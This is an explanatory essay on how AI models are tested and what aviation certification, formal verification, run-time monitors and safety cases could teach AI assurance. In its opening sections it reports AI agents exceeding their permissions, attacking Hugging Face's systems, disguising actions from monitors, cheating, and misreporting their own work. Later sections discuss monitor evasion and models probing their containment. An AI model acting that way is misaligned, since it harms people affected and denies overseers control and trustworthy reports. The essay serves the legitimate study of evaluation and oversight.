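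Developers often test models with fewer protections to see how the models themselves behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports one set of agent tests that left out the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show customers how often the complete product will comply with malicious requests.

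The incident also undermines the assumption that tests are independent. A tester who sees 1,200 isolated agents complete a task without attacking anyone has 1,200 pieces of evidence, but she may have only one if the agents can share discoveries and persuade each other. Test records can also be incomplete or misleading, since METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

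In this case, behaviour in training gave some warning of behaviour in a later test, but the people responsible for the response did not recognise its significance. OpenAI staff had seen an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the company later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during the model's training. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests. When it applied them to the records afterwards, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

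Anthropic had its own incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" and said that the disclosures had made it less certain. Milder problems have also appeared outside formal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around restrictions on data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says that the known cases had minimal effects, but they suggest that developers should not assume agents disregard limits only in artificial tests.

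### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

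The tests changed an expensive decision, which is better evidence of their value than clean results would have been. Any ability the model had to recognise the tests did not completely hide the problem. OpenAI could also reach its decision without knowing how often either model would fail in use, because comparing two models in similar tests can correctly show which is worse even if both measured failure rates are wrong.

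Because OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI would have made the same decision whether the warning was justified or a false alarm. Researchers can learn more from models that pass, because those models are released. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI released that model, so researchers with access to records of its use could look for a similar increase in unauthorised actions.

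Jain also described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. A model that gives up easily on difficult work is less useful, but one that keeps going may take steps that nobody approved, and the Hugging Face agents were an extreme case of this. A test that rewards only finished tasks will favour persistence, so testers also have to include tasks in which the right response is to stop and ask.

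Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour. If a later version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the pass will be weaker evidence than the failure was, because the training may have corrected the behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests. To find out, OpenAI will need tests it did not use to guide the training, preferably with cases drawn from real use.

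## How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aircraft manufacturers also want to use machine learning, for instance to recognise runways in camera images. Aviation authorities therefore have to decide how well they can predict the behaviour of a component that nobody programmed line by line. They have long certified equipment against numerical safety targets, so their answer is good evidence of how far aviation's methods extend to AI. So far they have mostly been willing to consider such components in narrow roles where a failure would not be disastrous.

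Most of these components are neural networks, as language models are. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. A training program, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives roughly the right answers on a large set of examples.

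### Why DO-178C does not fit a neural network

Under DO-178C, the aviation standard for software development, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. A reviewer of a program that controls an aircraft's spoilers can point to the line that checks the pilot's lever and to the requirement behind it. But no single weight in a neural network that recognises runways has a function that anyone could write down as a requirement.

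The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains which step of the process fails for machine learning. Engineers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and then show that the detailed requirements fully cover the general ones. In a trained network, the weights take the place of the detailed requirements, and nobody can trace thousands of weights to a general requirement such as "recognise the runway".

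Measuring test coverage does not help much either. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, so a coverage tool can reveal a path that no test has used. A neural network does much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage. A runway detector could pass that one test, on a sunny photograph, and still fail on every photograph taken in rain.

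DO-178C still applies to the software that runs a trained network. Once training has finished, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and the FAA regards programming that function into a flight computer as "entirely traditional". Engineers can verify that the computer calculates the function correctly, but they need other evidence that the function is the right one.

### The FAA's roadmap

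The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks. The regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and limit the effects of its failures, regardless of how the manufacturer built it. But the methods of showing compliance will have to change. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

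The FAA's roadmap separates learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. A manufacturer may use data collected in flight to train a better version of a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. A learning system has no fixed version to assess, and the FAA treats it as a low-priority research topic.

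The FAA wants to start with applications where mistakes matter less, such as experimental aircraft, small drones and minor functions on larger aircraft. For a small drone, it suggests that development assurance level D, the second lowest, may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. It would then use this experience to write general guidance. It planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for an advisory circular. In 2024, it thought methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

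The FAA and NASA are studying three "overarching properties" as an alternative to tracing code. Intent means the stated behaviour is what people want, and correctness means the system behaves as stated. Innocuity means anything else the system does has no unacceptable effect. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to establish for AI. For example, tests may confirm that a network recognises stop signs, but the network may also respond to red umbrellas, and its developers have no list of such extra behaviours to check.

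The FAA also avoids describing AI in human terms, and says AI cannot be a copilot. It does this partly to keep the designer responsible for the system, and partly because it is concerned that pilots who think of a system as a person will expect it to fail as a person would, when its malfunctions may be quite different.

### EASA's guidance and rulemaking proposal

EASA began earlier than the FAA and chose to write general guidance before approving individual products. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, its main requirements include the following:

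- **A stated operational design domain.** The applicant describes the conditions in which the system will work. For a runway detector, these might include the types of runway, the weather, the time of day and the range of camera angles.
- **Suitable data.** The data must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of those conditions. The applicant also has to record how it collected and prepared them, so that an investigator can trace an error back to its source.
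- **Evidence of generalisation.** The applicant must give a quantified limit on how much worse the network may do on new data than on the data used to train it.
- **A frozen model.** Training takes place before the system enters service. If engineers later change the computer that runs the network, they have to work out which evidence they need to produce again.
- **Explanation and monitoring.** Users need enough information to interpret the system's output. The system must also record data in service, so that the company can notice when performance gets worse and investigators can study an accident.

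These requirements address several weaknesses of language-model testing. For example, a stated domain defines which inputs a test should cover, and a frozen model's service record still applies because the model has not changed. But a developer can meet the requirements only by giving up some of what makes a general-purpose model useful, because "any question in any language" is too broad to serve well as an operational design domain.

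EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the paper in June 2026 and gave the public ten weeks to comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. It also explores systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is working separately on regulation. In November 2025, it responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a further proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to each branch of aviation. EASA's overview of its AI work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, lists only the first proposal.

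### The joint standard and the FAA's objection

DO-178C works internationally because both American and European authorities accept it. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are preparing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to an August 2025 presentation (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, in aircraft and air traffic systems up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. At the time, their committee planned to publish it in mid-2026.

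Under the draft standard, developers define what the network must do, prepare the data, train the network and verify the result. They then install the network on the real hardware and verify it again, because a network trained on a powerful computer may behave slightly differently on a small one. Conventional standards still cover the surrounding software and hardware.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to measure the network's expected error, state how confident they are in that measurement, and show how much a small change in the input alters the output. They must also show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

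For conventional flight software, authorities accept a rigorous process in place of a measured failure rate. They have less reason to do so for neural networks, because no long service record links a particular way of training them to a low rate of failure. The FAA's demand for direct measurements is therefore sensible, but measurements can only show that a system meets modest safety targets.

### Approved and excluded uses

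The clearest example of approval so far is a modest one, for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how Collins can show that the function complies with the rules. The function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, also wrote in 2025 that EASA expected to give its first formal approvals by the end of that year.

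EASA says it will at first reject applications that use machine learning at levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The standards committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels either. The zero-failure bound shows how much harder they would be to support with tests:

| Level | Severity of failure | Target per flight hour | Test hours without a failure, for 95 percent confidence | Covered by the planned first issue |
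|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Yes |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | No |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | No |

The authorities did not derive their limit from this calculation. EASA cites a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance methods. But the limit falls roughly where testing becomes impractical. A company with a good simulator could run 300,000 hours of tests, while 30 million would be difficult and three billion almost impossible.

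### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

Engineers can sometimes avoid this limit by proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. The best-known attempt involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice came from tables that took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in a few megabytes.

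Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: no turn, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. For example, it proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network will never advise that no turn is needed. Such a proof covers every point in those ranges, whereas testers could try a million encounters and still miss a dangerous one between two test points.

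The method relies on the simplicity of each neuron, which either passes on its total or outputs zero. If someone knew which of the two each neuron did, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons with two possibilities each give

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

combinations, far too many to check one at a time. Reluplex therefore considers the two possibilities for a neuron separately only when it has to, and can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

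The program proved most of the properties the researchers tried. It also found that some were false and produced inputs that violated them, which gave the developers specific errors to correct. Some proofs took many hours, and a few attempts ran out of time. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, where each extra neuron can double the work. Later programs are much faster, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

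Each proof covered only one piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of turns and on what the other aircraft does. The proofs also assumed that the sensors measured the other aircraft's position and speed correctly. The researchers chose which properties to prove, and a proof cannot show that they forgot one. MCAS did what its specification required, so proving that it met the specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

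Katz and colleagues could write down what they wanted to prove because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, and nobody can specify which combinations of them show a runway. It might be possible to prove that small changes to a particular image do not alter the network's answer, but that would not show that the network recognises runways in general. Computers fast enough to analyse much larger networks would not solve this problem.

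### From an aircraft target to a network requirement

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes a statistical approach to a network that works with images. His example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if they are about to pass one. It can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning. He derives a requirement for the network in four steps:

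1. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a malfunction of the warning is a minor failure condition. Its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes and gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each, or one missed sign in 5,000.
4. The system takes 12 images as it approaches a sign and issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

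The number of images depends on how far the aircraft travels before it can stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect the sign within 85 metres. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft covers 46 metres before it starts braking, and it needs another 20 to stop. This leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for detection.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least seven in 12 images is

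Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This gives:

| Misses per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 260 |

So the network could miss the sign in 12.4 percent of images and still meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. He calculates that testers need about 26,400 independent images to establish with high confidence that the measured rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. A company could easily run a test of that size.

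This calculation is unusual because engineers normally assign no failure probability to flight software. Like other software, a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image. But the images it receives vary, so it can still have an error rate, the fraction of images it gets wrong. That rate is meaningful only if engineers know how often each kind of image occurs, which is one reason EASA wants a carefully described operational design domain.

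The weak point is the assumption that the network's errors on different images are independent. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If the network misses 10 percent of images, but always succeeds or fails on all 12 images of a given sign together, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying that the system meets it. This argument is only partly convincing, because a network could meet the 10 percent requirement while the system missed far too many signs. Testers must also run the system on whole approaches to signs. By the zero-failure bound, 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 approaches. This kind of testing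 is practical for a minor failure condition but not for a catastrophic one.

Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign. Even so, his method produces a testable prediction. If airports installed the system and it missed one sign in 500, engineers would know that something was wrong and could examine the assumptions one by one. Most benchmark scores for language models cannot be checked this way, because nobody has derived them from a limit on harm.

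### Limiting a network with a simple monitor

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and try to prevent its mistakes from causing harm. In run-time assurance, a simpler program monitors the network while it operates. If the network gives a dangerous command, the monitor blocks it and switches to a backup. Engineers can develop the monitor and the backup by conventional methods, since neither needs machine learning.

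Suppose that the network gives a dangerous command u times an hour. The monitor misses a fraction m of these commands, and the backup fails in a fraction f of the cases where the system needs it. When m and f are small, the rate of dangerous outcomes is roughly

u(m + f).

If the network gives one dangerous command in 1,000 hours, and m and f are each one in 10,000, the system fails about twice in ten million hours. To reduce this to one failure in a billion hours, m and f would have to add up to no more than one in a million. The network can therefore be fairly unreliable only if the monitor and backup are very reliable, including in the situations that confuse the network.

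This approach works only if checking a command is easier than choosing it. Finding the altitude that saves the most fuel may take a complicated calculation, but a short program can check that an altitude is above the mountains and within the aircraft's limits. The approach also requires a safe alternative and enough time to switch to it. An aircraft in cruise can usually stay at its present altitude, but one about to touch down has fewer options.

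Checking camera images is harder. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, 2020) studied an uncrewed aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. A network with more than two million adjustable numbers used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller steered. The researchers built a second model that continually calculated the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the line. This model allowed for images unlike those used in training, because they had found in earlier work that such images could mislead the network.

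The earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), suggested that a system could use such calculations to decide when to switch to a backup. But the second model also learned from simulated images and included 280 decision trees, so it was not the simple, verified monitor that run-time assurance calls for. A monitor that compared the aircraft's position from satellite navigation with a map of the runway would be easier to verify, if the position was accurate enough.

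The FAA has not yet settled how to assess these arrangements. It asks how a manufacturer would show that the monitor is correct, how much confidence the backup warrants, and why the aircraft doesn't use the backup all the time if it is safe. The usual answer is that the backup is less useful. For example, a system that stops the aircraft on a taxiway whenever its confidence is low may be safe, but the aircraft won't reach the gate if confidence is always low. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance and recommended new standards for AI and more work on real-time monitoring.

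### Monitoring a general-purpose assistant

Checking a general-purpose assistant's action is sometimes easier than choosing the action. If an assistant may spend no more than $100, a few lines of code can block any larger payment, regardless of how the assistant decided on it. A program can also detect attempts to open files the assistant has no permission to read. These limits work because someone can define a violation exactly without understanding the assistant's task.

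Most harmful answers have no such definition. Judging whether chemical instructions would produce a poison takes a good deal of chemical knowledge, and judging whether a change to a program contains a hidden weakness may take as much understanding of the program as the model that wrote the change has. Companies therefore use other AI models as monitors, but they must then measure the monitors' error rates too. Individually harmless actions may also add up to a harmful one, so checking each action separately may not be enough.

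Aircraft engineers work out the backup for a particular function before the flight, but a general-purpose assistant would need one for almost any task its users might give it. Often a chatbot can safely decline to answer, or an agent can stop and ask its user. But refusing to help someone who has taken an overdose could be dangerous, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave both the old and new copies incomplete.

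Attackers can learn what gets past the monitor and so raise the fraction of dangerous outputs it misses, which makes the comparison even less favourable. The model may also try to evade the monitor, as some agents in the Hugging Face incident disguised their actions.

General-purpose models may enter aviation more easily as tools on the ground. The FAA says large language models might be useful for testing software and finding gaps in safety reports, though it warns that they can invent material. EASA says that an AI tool may not need qualification, the approval that lets engineers rely on its output, if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. An engineer could then use a test drafted by a model without knowing how often the model makes mistakes, but she would have to check each draft properly, and EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much.

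## What would let test results support stronger claims

Aircraft engineers can draw conclusions from test results because they have theories about what the results mean. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of MC/DC, the strictest test-coverage requirement for flight software. After MC/DC testing, testers know that they ran the tests and found no errors, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a measured claim. The testers want to establish a useful claim, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. A theory of what MC/DC testing reveals lets them infer the useful claim from the measured one.

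Testers of AI models mostly rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence, because no theory leads "from something measured to something useful". They also doubt that more of the same testing would help. A critical system needs confidence orders of magnitude higher than an everyday product, and engineers reach it with different methods.

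This criticism is too sweeping for common failures, since OpenAI's deployment simulation forecast the rates of common kinds of misbehaviour fairly well without any theory of how the model works. A tester does need a theory for rarer failures or new kinds of use, because she has to reason beyond what anyone has observed.

### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Suppose that a company wants to let an AI agent do office work for its staff. A very short safety case might look like this:

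| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In office work, the agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 1,000 |
| Evidence | The agent completed 3,000 test tasks, each about an hour long, without an unauthorised action |
| Assumption | Office tasks resemble the test tasks |
| Doubt | Staff leave the agent working for days, so it may meet obstacles that never come up in an hour |

By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that an agent fails on at most one in 1,000 tasks, but only for tasks like those tested. Suppose the test tasks took an hour at most, but users may give the agent tasks that last for days. The results then no longer justify the claim, although it may still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of doubt a defeater. In a finished safety case, the company must have refuted every defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining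 risk. Here it could test the agent on tasks that last for days, or limit the claim to shorter tasks and stop the agent after an hour.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It says that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. That is useful evidence that the new tests predict something about behavior in use, but they cover failures that OpenAI already knew about.

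Evidence can also be weak because it fits the opposite claim almost as well. Suppose that a reviewer considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model would pass a certain test 99 times in 100, and an unsafe one that usually recognises tests would pass it 95 times in 100. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 percent.

The reviewer has learned almost nothing. If an unsafe model would pass only ten times in 100, the same result would raise the probability that the model is safe to 91 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim it supports were false. To answer, a reviewer has to know how an unsafe model would behave in the test.

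### How sure a reviewer has to be

A safety case also has to state how confident its reviewers are. Suppose that they are 95 percent sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, and have no idea how often it fails if they are wrong. In the worst case it then fails every time, so the probability of a failure at the next use could be as high as

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5 percent.

Nearly all of this comes from the reviewers' doubt. The low failure rate in the claim hardly affects it.

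Reviewers can improve on this by saying how wrong they might be. For example, they may be 99 percent sure that even if the first claim is false, the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The worst case then falls to about one in 1,800. Bloomfield and Rushby mention such a method, which they call a "chain of confidence". The chain can support a limit of one in a billion only if it continues until the remaining doubt is below one in a billion. Nobody can reduce doubt that far by expert opinion alone, which is one reason aviation's long service record matters so much.

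Doubts also accumulate within an argument. If a case depends on 20 assumptions and reviewers are 99 percent sure of each, the probability that at least one is false could be as high as 20 percent. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify such doubts about an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found this hard, but the attempt led them to improve the argument. For now, that may be the best reason to ask reviewers for a number, because nobody has checked whether AI safety claims that reviewers hold with 95 percent confidence turn out to be true 95 percent of the time.

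### The criticism from safety engineers

Safety cases for AI became popular after two papers in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The second paper, *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, proposed that companies and governments use safety cases, citing their use in aviation and nuclear power.

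Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written cases about whether to release a finished model, in which they argue that the model is safe because the developer tested it and found no problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in its tests, when the main reason to trust it is the care engineers took in designing it.

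They also found weaknesses in how researchers construct the arguments. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but doesn't explain why the evidence supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an explanation a theory. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case without proper risk assessment can become merely a way to approve a decision someone has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

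A case that covered training could include a decision to change the training so that a model learns less about biological weapons. But developers know much less about the effects of such decisions than aircraft engineers know about theirs. An engineer can calculate how adding a second hydraulic line affects safety, while a developer who removes documents from the training data has to test the model to find out whether the removal worked. Evidence from development will therefore remain less informative for AI than for aircraft until researchers can connect training choices to behaviour.

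According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable when the people writing the case want to release the product.

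### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved safety cases to an earlier stage by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

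The guidelines cover three kinds of technical protection: training a model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring what it does. They also set out how people should challenge the argument. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for the training run writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
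3. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid.
5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

The dissent addresses complacency and confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the main hazards in assurance. The last step treats the safety case as an argument that new information can overturn. But the dissenter and the senior leaders work for the company that wants to train the model, and they cannot supply the missing theory.

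The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. This gap is the opposite of the one Feakins and colleagues criticised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

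By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. It therefore relies heavily on isolating models, and trains its most advanced ones without live internet access. This makes the safety argument easier, because engineers understand how a network connection works much better than why a model decides to attack someone. A very capable model may still find a way out, so OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The isolation argument also doesn't apply to a product that customers connect to the internet, so there OpenAI needs evidence about the model's behaviour.

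### Predicting success from measured abilities

Researchers are working on several kinds of theory that could provide evidence for stronger claims. One would use the abilities a task requires to predict whether a model will succeed at it. To support a safety case, its predictions would have to hold for tasks unlike those in the tests, and its uncertainty estimates would have to be accurate.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks and models on the same set of scales. Their method has three steps:

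1. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each test question demands on 18 scales, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. Eleven scales concern mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern other sources of difficulty.
2. The researchers give the questions to the model they want to study and record how its success rate falls as the demands rise. This gives its level of ability on each scale.
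3. They rate the demands of a new question and compare them with the model's abilities.

In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. A developer can also see that she would have to improve the second ability, which she couldn't learn from an average benchmark score.

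The scales can separate kinds of difficulty that a benchmark score mixes together. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble requires understanding that she has a false belief about where it is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate scale measures volume. For example, a test of ten easy additions, with credit only if all ten are right, is harder than one addition but doesn't require more mathematical ability.

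Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. They then trained a small program for each model to predict the model's success from a question's demands. These programs predicted better than ones that worked from the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks not in the training data. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, put the accuracy at about 88 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

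An accuracy of 88 percent means about one wrong prediction in eight. It also has to be compared with simple guessing, since always predicting success for a model that solves 80 percent of questions gives 80 percent accuracy. The method could still be valuable if developers used it to choose a model's tasks, for example by accepting only those with a predicted success rate above 99.9 percent and sending the rest to a person. To check that prediction, they would need about 3,000 accepted tasks without a failure. If the scales work as intended, these tasks could come from many fields, and the result would also apply to a new field with the same demands.

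The main objection is that the method predicts what a model can do, not what it tends to do. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the cause was not that their task was too hard for them. Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for propensities, including those that affect safety, but a propensity may not behave like an ability. A model that can do a hard sum can usually do an easier one, but a model that does not cheat when the incentive is strong may still cheat when the incentive is weak and the cheating seems harmless.

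The experiments also used benchmark questions, which Zhou and colleagues call a narrow kind of evaluation. They think researchers have to solve the problems of benchmarks before they can properly assess models that interact with people. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. This saves computing time, but choosing test questions is much easier than predicting what an agent will do in a hospital.

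### Predicting the next model from a trend

Aircraft makers can use an old design's record because they change designs slowly. If AI models changed in a regular way, a developer could use the trend across past models similarly. The developer would have to show that this trend predicts the next model's dangerous abilities and tendencies accurately enough to plan safeguards.

The best-established trend concerns prediction itself. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and developers measure their average error, called the loss. As developers use more computation for training, the loss follows a curve of the form

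L = E + A / Cᵅ.

Here C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that the loss can't go below however much computation is used, and A and α are numbers that researchers estimate from small models. Suppose a small model's loss is 0.50 above the floor, and using ten times as much computation reduces this gap to 0.40. If the trend continues, another tenfold increase will reduce the gap to 0.32, and one more will reduce it to about 0.26.

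OpenAI used this method before it finished training GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve in part of a standard programming test, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation. Few AI forecasts have been this successful over so large an extrapolation.

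Forecasts of other test scores have been less accurate. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores to models trained with ten times as much computation. His average error was 6 percentage points for the total score on a set of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier data and found predictable trends in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

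One reason is that steady progress on each part of a task can produce a sudden jump on the whole. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and a single error spoils the result:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Testers who score only finished tasks may see almost no ability in two or three small models and then a great deal in the next. If they can measure success at each step, they may see the improvement coming. For a dangerous task such as making a weapon, they would have to know the steps and which ones a model can skip.

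In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using prediction error for safety decisions. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross one. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss, together with other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

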